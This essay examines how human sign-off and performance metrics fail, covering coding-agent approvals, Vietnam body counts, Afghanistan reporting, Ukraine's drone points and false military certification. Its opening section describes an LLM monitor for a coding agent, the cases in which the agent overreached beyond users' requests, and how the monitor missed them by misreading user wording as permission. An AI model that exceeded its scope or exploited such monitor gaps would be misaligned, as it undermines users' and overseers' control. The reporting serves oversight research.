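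Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved, reviewers were right to approve more, and they would also have commented less, since people usually comment on code they want changed. The finding about time is more useful for anyone who audits sign-offs. The median interval between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, most likely because requests waited longer in the queue. An auditor who mistook this interval for review time would conclude that scrutiny had more than tripled during a period when comments declined.

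### Fewer prompts, more attention?

By June 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* summarises an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically about 20 per cent of the time, and users with 750 sessions did so more than 40 per cent of the time. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* noted that the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They had moved from being in the loop, where they approved each action, to being on the loop, where they monitored the agent and could intervene. A log of approvals would not show most of the oversight they still provided.

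Anthropic responded with auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with automatic checks. Fixed rules allow harmless actions, such as reading a file. A language model judges the rest from the user's requests and the agent's commands. The model doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person takes over. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

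In an earlier test, the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises against using auto mode as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

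There is little evidence on whether people pay more attention to the prompts that remain. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 per cent after it retired irrelevant alerts. The fall could reflect better attention, but it could also occur if nobody changed their behaviour. If pharmacists override 930 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital then removes 500 of those 930, they will override 430 of the remaining 500, which is 86 per cent.

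In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed each action individually. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group that set them blocked about 40 per cent of the overreaching actions, compared with about 60 per cent in the group that reviewed every action.

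The group with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Because they had set the rules themselves, they may have assumed that any action still reaching them was acceptable. The groups' systems differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of fewer prompts, but it is decent evidence against assuming that people who see fewer prompts will review the remaining ones more carefully.

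Both of Yan's groups did far better than the 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's test. Overreach made up more than a third of Yan's actions, while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The difference fits the research on rare targets and suggests that removing prompts should help most when it makes bad cases more common among those left. Suppose a filter takes 1,000 files, 10 of them bad, and clears 901 without review, including 1 bad one by mistake. The reviewer sees 99 files, 9 of them bad. In the threshold model used earlier for target reviewers, the same officer would catch about 4 of those 9, compared with about 1 of 10 in the full pile. But if the filter blocks the obviously bad files itself, as auto mode does, bad files may stay rare in what reaches the person. A simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) similarly found that fewer prompts helped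 only if the remaining ones were those that mattered, though its rate of fatigue was assumed rather than measured.

Armed forces could not copy this method unchanged. In targeting, a filter that clears 901 files without review would approve 901 strikes without a human decision, which rules on human control are meant to prevent. Armed forces could still use a filter to choose which files get a longer review or a second reviewer, as long as a person also examined the others.

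### How close these workplaces are to a targeting cell

All of these people handle many similar decisions, usually while trying to finish something else, but the recommendations they review differ in quality. Most commands that a coding agent proposes are harmless, and the patient on the operating table is nearly always the right one, so careless approval usually has no bad consequences, as would be the case with accurate targeting software. Most drug alerts, however, are useless, which makes them a better guide to what happens when an army adds warnings to its targeting software and most of the warnings are false alarms.

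Mistakes are also easier to discover in civilian work than in war. A surgeon may see the patient again on the ward, a developer who approves the wrong deletion may notice within minutes and restore the files from a backup, and even Cigna's patients could appeal. An officer who approves a strike on the wrong building may never learn who was inside, and the people best placed to complain may be dead or on the other side of a front line. Doctors and developers also don't usually face an opponent who deliberately makes a barracks look like a school, or the reverse.

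Refusal also has worse consequences in war. A developer who rejects a command loses a few minutes, but an officer who rejects a target may lose it for good and have to explain why to a superior. This probably makes careless approval more tempting than in software. But officers know they are deciding whether people will die, while a person typing "yes" to a coding agent usually has no such reason to stop. Surgical teams come closest to combining trained staff, a clear hierarchy and a life at stake, and the observers in Houston and Britain still found them skipping checklist items.

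## Body counts and progress metrics from Vietnam to Ukraine

Armed forces have long managed by numbers. Most of their figures counted enemy dead or villages held, which is different from counting how often an officer rejected a target. But the figures usually came from units that reported on themselves to superiors who hoped for a particular answer, and armed forces could easily produce figures on human control in the same way.

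### A war without front lines

In the Second World War, generals could follow progress on a map. The war in South Vietnam had no front line to push forward, because the United States was defending a government that on paper already held the contested territory. General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces there from 1964 to 1968, relied heavily on attrition, hoping to reach a "crossover point" at which the communists lost soldiers faster than they could replace them. His headquarters needed to know how many had died to judge how close that point was, and the *body count*, the number of enemy dead that units reported after a fight, became the main measure of success for many combat units.

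In April 1967 Westmoreland told President Johnson that his forces seemed to have reached the crossover point in most of the country. Nine months later, in the Tet offensive, communist forces attacked more than a hundred towns and cities.

Even an accurate body count would have been a poor guide to progress. Analysts in Defence Secretary Robert McNamara's office found that the enemy started most of the fights and could therefore limit its losses by fighting less. The count depended on decisions in Hanoi as well as on how well American battalions fought.

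### From the patrol to Saigon

A body count started with a patrol leader, who was often under fire or working in the dark. The leader could count corpses, or guess from blood trails and what a helicopter crew had seen. The figure then went by radio to company, battalion, brigade, division and Westmoreland's headquarters in Saigon. At each level, someone could add dead the enemy had presumably carried away. Artillery batteries and aircraft crews also reported kills, so one corpse could appear in two reports.

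If four headquarters in a row each raise a body count by a fifth, 10 bodies become 10 × 1.2⁴, or about 21. The historian Christian Appy claims that American commanders exaggerated body counts by 100 per cent. An exaggeration of that size could build up from small additions, without a large lie by any one officer.

Some officers described large lies about body counts. Geoffrey Ward and Ken Burns's *The Vietnam War* (2017) cites a company commander whose men found 10 enemy bodies after a battle in which the company lost 78 men. The official report gave 475, and the commander blamed Westmoreland for the change. In the Army War College's *Study on Military Professionalism* (1970), junior officers said that superiors gave them quotas and sent them back to recount until they had enough. "Nobody out there believes the body count" was their dominant response.

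Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general, sent a questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had served in Vietnam and published the results in *The War Managers* (1977). Of those who replied, 61 per cent called the body count "often inflated". The generals answered after the war had gone badly, when some wanted to blame their superiors, and one named McNamara and Westmoreland. But they had passed these numbers up the chain of command themselves, so their answer reflected badly on them too.

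The total body count may have been accurate enough for historians to use, even though commanders could not trust the report from any particular village. The Pentagon counted 950,765 communist dead from 1965 to 1974, but its own officials thought the figure should be cut by 30 per cent, to about 665,000. The historian Guenter Lewy estimated that a third of that lower figure were civilians. Vietnam's defence ministry has since reported about 849,000 military dead between 1955 and 1975, a third of them outside combat, and more than 300,000 others still missing. Units counted some civilians as soldiers, which may have partly offset the soldiers whose bodies nobody found.

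### Speedy Express

The count also changed what soldiers did. Philip Caputo, a Marine officer who later wrote *A Rumor of War*, recalled a captain who offered an extra beer ration for each confirmed kill. Caputo also recalled the rule of thumb "If it's dead and Vietnamese, it's VC" (Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas). Under that rule, units could count dead civilians as enemy kills.

The best-documented case is Operation Speedy Express, which the 9th Infantry Division fought in the crowded Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969 under Major General Julian Ewell. Chuck Hagel, then a sergeant in the division and later Secretary of Defense, recalled that commanding officers measured a soldier's success by body count. David Hackworth, who commanded one of the division's battalions, blamed fabricated counts on pressure from senior officers.

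The division reported almost 10,900 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, or one for every 14 to 15 bodies. An Army inspector general later estimated that the operation had caused 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. If all of them died and the division counted them all as enemy dead, civilians made up 46 to 64 per cent of its count.

Even then, 3,900 to 5,900 bodies would remain, or five to eight for each weapon. The division said that helicopters had killed many guerrillas at night, when nobody could collect rifles, and that many guerrillas carried none. Both explanations are probably partly true, so the ratio alone can't show how many of the dead were civilians. But the ratio, which came from the division's own figures, was still a good reason to investigate. In 1969 the Army promoted Ewell to lieutenant general and gave him a larger command.

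### Enemy strength and the hamlets

Attrition also required an estimate of how many fighters the enemy had left. In 1967 Samuel Adams, a CIA analyst, argued from captured documents that the communists had up to 600,000 people, about twice the military's estimate. Westmoreland's staff wanted to keep the total near 300,000 and to leave out part-time village militias. The CIA accepted most of the staff's position that autumn. When CBS accused Westmoreland of a conspiracy in a 1982 documentary, he sued, then dropped the case in 1985 before the jury decided.

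His staff had an argument for leaving the militias out of the enemy total, since militiamen were poorly armed and hard to count. But units included dead militiamen in the body count. Subtracting those deaths from a total that had never included the militias made the enemy seem to shrink faster than it did.

In 1967 the Americans introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System, under which American advisers graded rural hamlets each month from A to E on 18 indicators of security and development. Roughly 250 advisers covered 12,500 hamlets, so each had to assign about 900 grades a month across about 50 hamlets. Many could not have visited all their hamlets in a month or spoken to the residents without an interpreter. Advisers were also supposed to help their districts improve, so low grades could look like a personal failure.

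A new version in 1970 reduced that temptation. Advisers answered more factual questions, and a computer worked out the grade using a formula they did not see. Advisers could still guess, but it was harder for them to aim for a B.

The grades proved useful to Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas, whose 2011 study found that bombing had shifted control of hamlets towards the Viet Cong. Comparing thousands of hamlets is easier than judging one, because random errors partly cancel out. The same would be true of override rates, but any bias shared by all reviewers would remain.

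In *No Sure Victory* (2011), the historian Gregory Daddis shows that Army headquarters collected data on many things as well as body counts, including the state of the roads and the loyalty of villages. He argues that the Army had plenty of measures but little idea which of them showed progress. This seems right about headquarters, and it is compatible with what happened in the Delta, because a general can receive dozens of indicators every month and still judge battalion commanders by one of them. For an audit of human control, which figures affect careers therefore matters more than how many an army collects.

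### Afghanistan's disappearing measures

After Vietnam, the US military became wary of the body count. General Tommy Franks said "We don't do body counts" early in the wars that followed the September 11 attacks. Commanders in Afghanistan instead reported on territory and on the Afghan forces they were training. In 2008, Congress created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) to look for waste and fraud in the American effort. SIGAR was the only one of 73 independent federal inspectors general outside a larger agency, which probably made it easier to publish unwelcome figures.

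Reported results can improve because the measure has been redefined. In 2011 the coalition changed the top rating for Afghan units from "independent" to "independent with advisors". The US Government Accountability Office found that this change partly explained why more units then received the top rating. SIGAR's *What We Need to Learn* (2021) criticised agencies for treating individual projects as successful once they had completed their tasks, whether or not they served any larger goal.

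The size of the Afghan forces was also doubtful. Commanders kept *ghost soldiers* on the rolls, men who had deserted, died or never existed, and pocketed their pay. In 2019 the reported strength of the army and police fell by about 42,000 when the coalition stopped relying on the Afghans' own reports and used a payroll system that checked each person's fingerprints and other biometric data. Khalid Payenda, a former Afghan finance minister, told the BBC in 2021 that most of the 300,000 soldiers and police on the books did not exist. The 2019 drop is better evidence, because Payenda had no full count and, as a minister in a fallen government, had reason to blame its generals.

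The figures on territory stopped. The share of districts under government control fell from 72 per cent in November 2015 to 54 per cent in October 2018, the radio station WPSU (2019) reported. In January 2018 the Pentagon ordered SIGAR not to publish some of this data, although it was unclassified. The Pentagon soon called the order a mistake, and the released figures showed that the share of districts under insurgent control or influence had doubled since 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018).

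In November 2017, General John Nicholson, then the commander in Afghanistan, called control of the population the "most telling" measure of success, FDD's Long War Journal (2019) noted. By April 2019, the NATO-led mission had stopped assessing it district by district. The mission said the assessments were "of limited decision-making value" to Nicholson's successor, Stars and Stripes reported. According to Marine Corps Times' *Classified or nonexistent*, the mission added that insurgent influence did not indicate whether its strategy was working, particularly after the United States appointed an envoy for reconciliation.

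That explanation makes some sense, because if the aim had become a peace settlement, the number of districts might matter less than whether the Taliban would negotiate. But the mission dropped the measure after three years of decline, and it could have kept publishing the figures for others to use. SIGAR's head, John Sopko, complained that almost every measure of success or failure was now "classified or nonexistent".

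By 2018 the American command in Kabul was again publicising numbers of enemy dead, and in September 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said on television that the United States had killed more than a thousand Taliban in ten days. Because a kill count can only go up, it could not show that the war was going badly, as measures of territory could.

An army that published its override rates could likewise redefine an override, or stop publishing, when the figures looked bad. An outside body would have to notice the change, and these bodies can be shut down. SIGAR's final report stated that the agency was due to close by law on 31 January 2026 (SIGAR, 2026).

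### Points for filmed kills in Ukraine

Since August 2024, Ukrainian drone units have earned "ePoints" for confirmed hits and spent them on drones and other equipment in an online shop. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister and later the defence minister, was responsible for the scheme. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* reports that more than 400 units had joined, and UNN's later *Payments under the ePoints program are delayed* puts their orders at more than 750,000 items.

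A claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). Typically, one comes from the attack drone and cuts out on impact, and the other comes from a surveillance drone that films what is left. Soldiers upload the footage to DELTA, the armed forces' battlefield software, and specialists from Brave1, a government programme for defence technology, check it. Some of these specialists told the BBC (*Kill Russian soldiers, win points*) that they distinguish "hit" from "destroyed". When the BBC reported this, a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a damaged one 20.

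These checks remove much of what went wrong in Vietnam. A patrol leader there could report an invented body by radio, whereas a Ukrainian crew would have to fake two matching videos. Two units also can't easily both collect points for the same tank if the same office sees both claims. The head of Britain's armed forces, Sir Rich Knighton, watched the process at a command post near the front. Parker (2026), in *UK defence chief goes close to Ukraine ‘kill zone’*, reported that each claimed kill was independently assessed before it joined the running total, which rose by eight in two hours. Knighton was still uncomfortable with turning killing into a game.

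Strict proof requirements lead to undercounting. Shevko (2025), in *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*, describes a crew that killed 11 soldiers and destroyed 10 vehicles but needed footage from two drones at once to log them. Often one recording is missing, because the signal drops or the second drone is busy directing artillery. Pilots who strike 10 or 15 kilometres behind the Russian lines may get nothing for it. The official record therefore favours targets that are easy to film. According to the website of the President of Ukraine (2026), drones destroy more than 80 per cent of enemy targets. If that figure rests on the same videos, the same bias might affect it, since drones film their own attacks, unlike artillery shells.

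The checkers also have a difficult job. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports that Ukraine recorded 257,264 drone hits in October 2026, or about 8,300 a day, up from about 105,800 for the month of January. If each hit became a claim and took two minutes to check, the work would require 35 analysts on eight-hour shifts. That is feasible, but if nearly all claims are sound, the analysts may start to miss the rare false ones, as people did in the laboratory searches. Neither the BBC nor The Washington Post reports what share of claims the analysts reject, or whether anyone checks their decisions.

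### What the points did to target choice

The government uses point values to steer the units. "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes", Fedorov told the BBC. Early on, a dead infantryman earned 2 or 3 points, depending on the account. At 2 points, a tank was worth 20 soldiers. According to Shevko, some crews chased armoured vehicles while Russian infantry came dangerously close. After an argument between drone commanders and the General Staff, the value of a soldier rose to 6 points, and later to 12. At 12 points, a tank at its old value was worth just over three soldiers.

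Other point values changed too. In June 2025 the drone pilot Oleksandr Karpiuk complained that killing a skilled Russian drone operator earned only 3.2 points. By November it earned 25, and capturing a soldier with a drone earned 120, according to The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025). Al-Majdalani (2026) notes in *Gamified War in Ukraine* that evacuating wounded comrades by ground robot also earns more than hitting an infantry position. Unlike a bare body count, point values can therefore favour taking prisoners and saving lives as well as killing.

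The effect of the points on the fighting is less clear. Ukrainian officials told The Guardian that drone teams in the scheme killed or wounded 18,000 Russians in September 2025. Russian casualties that month were double those of the previous October, which The Guardian attributed partly to the increase in points for infantry. But the same officials said the number of units taking part had also jumped from 95 in August to 400, and more units upload more videos. Russia was also pulling its vehicles back and sending small groups of infantry forward, so crews would have hit more soldiers regardless of the points offered. It is also unclear when the points for infantry doubled. The Washington Post placed the change in the autumn of 2025, but Shevko had already reported 12 points in June.

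The evidence of gaming is limited but specific. A soldier who called himself Dymytro told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some attacked already disabled vehicles to earn more points. Video does not prevent these repeat attacks, because they are real strikes. Shevko reports that some units kept intelligence from their neighbours or moved drones from quiet sectors to busy ones, which left positions exposed.

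Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone regiment, blames this on selfish commanders, whom he calls a minority. He described two units that had jointly destroyed three vehicles and each insisted that the other take the credit for the disputed one. He also told The Guardian that crews sometimes receive orders to hit low-scoring targets for the sake of the battle. His regiment is among the ten most successful in the scheme, so he has reason to like it, but such orders are an important safeguard because they allow a commander to overrule the scoring.

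Vitaliy Deynega, the founder of the Come Back Alive foundation, which supplies Ukrainian troops, complained in dev.ua's *With the weight of ePoints* that a table of coefficients now often sets priorities instead of the commander and the situation. He argued that a unit earns nothing for keeping a town from being surrounded, and that the cheap ground robots that spare infantrymen's lives have to compete for what remains of the budget. This is another example of the multitask problem, in which hits are the measurable task.

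The scheme also has benefits. Units choose their own equipment, and stocked items arrive in 7 to 10 days on average, according to UNN, though some units told Shevko in 2025 that they had waited months. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Business Insider, in an article reposted by Low (2026), that updates to the scheme were pushing units towards more challenging targets and seemed to be having an effect. Revising a points system after complaints is clearly better than leaving it alone.

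President Volodymyr Zelensky wants Russian losses to reach about 50,000 a month, more than the reinforcements Russia can send. Westmoreland sought the same crossover point in Vietnam, and although Ukraine has better evidence of each death, its strategy has the same weakness. The analyst Franz-Stefan Gady told The Washington Post that Russia was probably losing more men than it recruited but would not run out of manpower. Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group noted that Ukraine's totals combine the dead with the wounded, some of whom may return to fight. NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills* reports that the scheme itself awards 12 points for a killed soldier and 8 for a wounded one, so the ambiguity is in the totals the government publishes.

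### Does video make killing more lawful?

In the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025), two American military lawyers argue for Ukraine's system of awarding units points for filmed strikes. They say that requiring units to film attacks gives investigators a record of what was hit, and that crews have a material reason to obey the law if the state rewards only lawful strikes. They admit that a unit might withhold doubtful footage, or could strike on incomplete intelligence to earn points. They expect the shortage of munitions to restrain such strikes, but that restraint seems weak because units earn more munitions for hits.

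The lawyers also observe that the scheme does not seem designed to let superiors question operational decisions. An analyst in Kyiv has to establish that a soldier is dead, not that the attack was lawful. The Washington Post describes a video in which a Russian soldier sees the drone, throws his hands above his head and starts to run. The Post took this for panic. An investigator might ask whether he was trying to surrender, and could look at the footage, which was not possible when a farmer was killed in the Mekong Delta. The footage is an improvement, but it helps only if someone other than those counting the kills asks whether the attack was lawful.

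Flaws in this archive could also spread to software trained on it. Averre reports that an AI-training platform holds about five million annotated battlefield images, most of them supplied by DELTA, and that Ukraine uses them to train target recognition. Fedorov told The Guardian that crews have an incentive to use drones in which AI recommends targets and steers the last moments of flight. If crews film what earns points, the training images will show more of those targets than of others, and the software may be less reliable at recognizing whatever earns no points.

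### From counting bodies to counting approvals

A body count measures a result, while a review time or override rate measures a process. Results leave traces that someone else can check, such as weapons, graves and video from a second drone, but an officer's attention leaves far fewer. The Ukrainian remedy of video evidence therefore can't simply be applied to the approval process, because a camera behind the reviewer would show a person looking at a screen but not how closely they were paying attention.

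Rewarding body counts gave soldiers a reason to kill people they would otherwise have left alone. Gaming a review time or a rejection quota is usually less deadly in itself, but the false reassurance it creates may allow bad strikes to continue.

Of the problems seen in Vietnam, pressure from above is the most directly relevant to cells that approve targets. Ewell's officers knew he wanted a high body count, and the commander of an approval cell would also know which number superiors wanted. An army is likely to measure both how many targets the cell clears and how well it reviews them. If promotion depends on the first, officers will probably find a way to make the second look acceptable. In Vietnam, likewise, tracking many other indicators did not protect civilians from Ewell's demand for a high body count.

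Metrics for human control rely only partly on self-reporting, the weakness of body counts. Software records the time of a click automatically, so a reviewer can't falsify it as easily as a patrol leader could inflate a body count. But the typed rationale is self-reported, and so is any box an officer ticks to confirm having studied the images. Auditors should trust these fields less than the automatic ones.

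The cost of a false entry can be put in a simple formula. Suppose that a false claim earns g points if it passes and costs a penalty L if somebody detects it, which happens with probability q. A unit that cares only about points gains from lying when (1 − q)g > qL, or

q < g / (g + L)

If a false kill claim earns 12 points when it is accepted and loses 120 when it is detected, lying gains points on average only when the chance of detection is below 1 in 11. If a detected claim simply earns no points, a unit loses nothing by submitting a doubtful one. The BBC and The Washington Post mention no penalty for rejected claims in Ukraine, so the scheme may depend mainly on how hard it is to fake the footage.

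Approving without reading saves a few minutes, and the chance of detection, q, is close to zero because the log looks much the same either way. A harsher penalty would therefore have little effect unless headquarters first raised the chance of detection.

Ukraine could also correct its point values more easily because its own forces saw the effects of the errors. Crews who chased vehicles could see the infantry coming towards them, and commanders complained to the General Staff within months. By contrast, when an officer approves a bad target without reading the file, the people who notice are usually those under attack, and they can't raise the error at the monthly briefing.

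## False certification inside armed forces

Most of what armed forces certify leaves no video, unlike drone strikes in Ukraine. Commanders report that soldiers have finished training and that vehicles work, and contractors report that aircraft are safe to fly. Researchers and official inquiries have sometimes compared such reports with what people did.

### More training than days

In 2002 a study at the US Army War College added up all the training that the Army required of a company in a year. It came to 297 days, but company commanders had only 256 days available, enough for 86 per cent of it. Ten years later, Army inspectors visited 16 locations where units were preparing to deploy and found that companies could not complete all their mandatory tasks at any of them.

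Commanders could rarely admit this. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) examines what they reported instead. Wong and Gerras, both retired Army officers who worked at the War College, held discussions with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders, and with some civilians. Officers usually began by denying that they had ever filed a false report. After about 20 minutes they started to describe what they did, in phrases such as "checking the box" and "giving them what they want". Some called it prioritising, or accepting prudent risk.

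One captain described squads of nine in which the smartest soldier took an online course nine times so that everyone had a certificate. Another had reported for months that 90 per cent of the unit's vehicles were ready, knowing that they would break down if anyone ordered them to move. Officers' appraisal forms must also confirm regular counselling sessions, and the officer and two superiors must sign them. According to Wong and Gerras, the quarterly sessions hardly ever happen, and officers invent dates that don't fall on weekends. Three signatures add little assurance when all three people save time by signing, which is a reason to doubt that adding another name would make target approval safer.

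Both the people who wrote the reports and the people who received them knew that the reports were decoupled from what units did. "We don't trust our compliance data", a member of the Army staff in the Pentagon said. In one brigade, the commander's weekly report was due on Friday, so the battalions wrote theirs on Thursday and the companies on Wednesday, describing events that had not happened yet.

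False reporting continued in combat. Junior leaders in Afghanistan and Iraq had to produce a PowerPoint "storyboard" after every contact with the enemy. One captain began reusing old storyboards for similar incidents, and a senior officer said that people avoided the work by not reporting contacts. An officer in another unit recalled that some companies returned fire without an accurate location for the target, and that those who knew kept quiet. Because of the storyboard rule, headquarters probably knew less about some fights than it would have learned from a short radio message.

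But officers did not falsify everything. One said that people report casualties and enemy contact quickly and accurately because they know what the reports are for. Officers might likewise write more honest reasons for a strike if they saw that somebody read them. But letting individuals decide which reports must be honest is risky, because they disagree about what is trivial. Some officers thought it acceptable to hide an accidental shot, while others considered it a serious breach of discipline.

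Wong and Gerras also argue that lying becomes easier with distance. An officer who would never tell a superior face to face that untrained soldiers had completed their training may still tick a box certifying it. They take this claim from research on ethics and did not test it themselves. If it is right, a click is about the worst way for officers to confirm that they have examined a target.

Their main remedy is for the Army to ask less of its officers. A central authority would weigh the total burden of requirements, instead of letting each headquarters add its own, and the Army would check minor matters by sampling or auditing rather than relying on officers' word. Leaders would talk openly about the problem and accept an honest report of 85 per cent compliance in some areas, which is almost exactly the level that was possible according to the 2002 count.

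### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

Nuclear missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana took regular tests of their knowledge. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but commanders also used the scores to decide who deserved promotion, so an officer who passed with 93 per cent still fell behind in the competition for promotion. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that officers had been sharing answers by phone.

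The Malmstrom cheating investigation ultimately implicated 100 officers, but nine of the allegations were unsubstantiated, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Malmstrom Cheating Investigation Wraps Up*. The other 91 made up almost half of the base's roughly 190 launch officers. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* reports that, of the 79 officers whose conduct the investigation found unacceptable, 28 had both sent and received answers, and five had only known about the cheating and failed to report it.

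According to the Observer-Reporter, investigators found that commanders had demanded perfection while tacitly condoning rule-bending, but that none had known about the specific forms of cheating. The commanders therefore knew less about the cheating than the Army's staff knew about the Army's training reports, though some had wilfully ignored cheating.

The scores could not have revealed the cheating, because everyone expected near-perfect marks. It might have stayed hidden without a drug investigation that led to two officers at the base, Newstalk KGVO reported. Tony Carr, a retired Air Force officer quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, argued that the cheating began before the accused arrived. Three-quarters of them were lieutenants, who had more likely adopted local standards than invented them. The argument is plausible, but the share of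 lieutenants is weak evidence for it, since missile crews are mostly aged 22 to 27 and would include many lieutenants anyway.

The Air Force removed nine commanders and let the head of the wing resign, but punished nobody above the wing. It also made the test pass/fail, which removes the reason to turn a 93 into a 100, though an officer who expects to fail can still gain by cheating. Commanders can no longer tell a 91 from a 99, but this is a small loss if many of the 99s were false. Headquarters could similarly treat all review times above a reasonable minimum as equal, so that officers have no reason to pad them further.

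### A safety case for an aircraft that everyone thought was safe

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, an old reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A hot pipe had ignited leaked fuel. Eighteen months earlier, the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had finished the aircraft's *safety case*, a document that is supposed to set out, with evidence, why a system is safe enough to use.

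The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, which appeared as the UK government's *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract in the London Review of Books. It missed the key dangers, and Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". Those who worked on it assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the task became what he called a paperwork and "tick-box" exercise, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

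The review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes a 2004 handover that misled the ministry. The contractor, BAE Systems, presented the work as complete although it had left hazards marked "Open" and "Unclassified". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, then supported the work without reading BAE's reports.

The people involved in this case thought they already knew the answer. Budget cuts and reorganisation had distracted the ministry, but unlike in the Army's training reports, having too many tasks for the time available was not the main problem. This case may be the closest parallel to a targeting cell with accurate software. After months without a known mistake, the cell's officers could come to treat each approval as paperwork for a conclusion they already hold, without feeling that they are lying.

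Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations. One was to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", because the old name suggests the conclusion before the case is made. He also wanted them to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". The government accepted 80 recommendations and rejected four, including the new name, according to the Military Aviation Authority (2014), a regulator that the ministry set up in response to the recommendations. Haddon-Cave was still arguing against "paper safety" eight years after his review, in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017).

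The name probably matters less than the question people have to answer. A question about the expected military advantage presupposes that the strike is a good idea. If a targeting form required the officer to give the strongest reason to call off the strike, the officer would at least have to look for one.

### The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme

American law requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which helps commands prevent and investigate harm to civilians. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan with 133 actions under 11 objectives, due by the end of September 2025. The Department of War Inspector General (2026) reported in May that the Pentagon had not fully achieved any of the 11 objectives. The Joint Staff replied that it had completed the first objective.

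In February 2025 the inspector general rated seven of the plan's objectives "mostly complete" (an appendix lists six), but the standard was generous. An action counted as mostly complete if more than half of the organisations responsible had finished it or were on track to, even if late. An objective counted if more than half of its actions were complete or mostly complete. An objective with ten actions, each assigned to ten organisations, could therefore be "mostly complete" with 36 of its 100 tasks on track and none finished. By July 2025 the inspector general considered all 11 objectives at risk.

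A steering committee of senior officials was supposed to supervise the work. It met seven times between December 2022 and December 2024, and had not met again by September 2025. It did not settle which office was responsible for each action until December 2024, and some entries still read "combatant commands", which was no clearer than before. Organisations reported their own progress in a tracking tool whose data an official in the Pentagon's policy office called incomplete and inaccurate. Officials refused to let the inspectors access the tool or observe a meeting.

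The Joint Staff said it had verified the commands' reports, in many cases against documents, and had required coordination by a one-star officer. It also said nobody had used the tool. These checks would be better than self-reports alone, but the inspector general found that the Joint Staff's reply included no new evidence.

In February 2025 the acting head of policy and the Secretary of the Army each proposed abolishing the centre or cutting it heavily. The Secretary of War had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the department acted as if he had. One command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff by March 2025. The Army stopped funding an unfinished database of civilian harm, which users had found unusable. The centre once had 40 civilian staff. The Intercept (2026) quotes Wes Bryant, the centre's former head of harm assessments, as saying that most of the remaining employees'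 work was "being thrown into the wind".

The department's defence illustrates nominal compliance. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, wrote that the department had complied with one law by naming a senior official for civilian casualties, and with another because the centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the laws also set out duties for the official and the centre, such as overseeing compliance and passing on lessons from past strikes. Another duty is to report on the centre every year. Filling a post and filing a report costs far less than investigating a strike; the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) cost about $2,450 to produce, by its own estimate.

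Sources disagree about how much of this was illegal. The inspector general wrote only that the department "may not comply" with its own policy, which the law requires. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* treats the findings as violations of policy and law. At a hearing, Congressman Adam Smith told the Army's leader that the Army was breaking the law, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. The former head of harm assessments called the inspector general's report a "whitewash", according to The Intercept.

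Finishing the plan's 133 actions would not have shown that fewer civilians were dying. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the department set goals for the plan's effects and measure them, but the department disagreed. Some officials told the auditors that they did not know what the plan was ultimately meant to achieve.

### How common is false certification?

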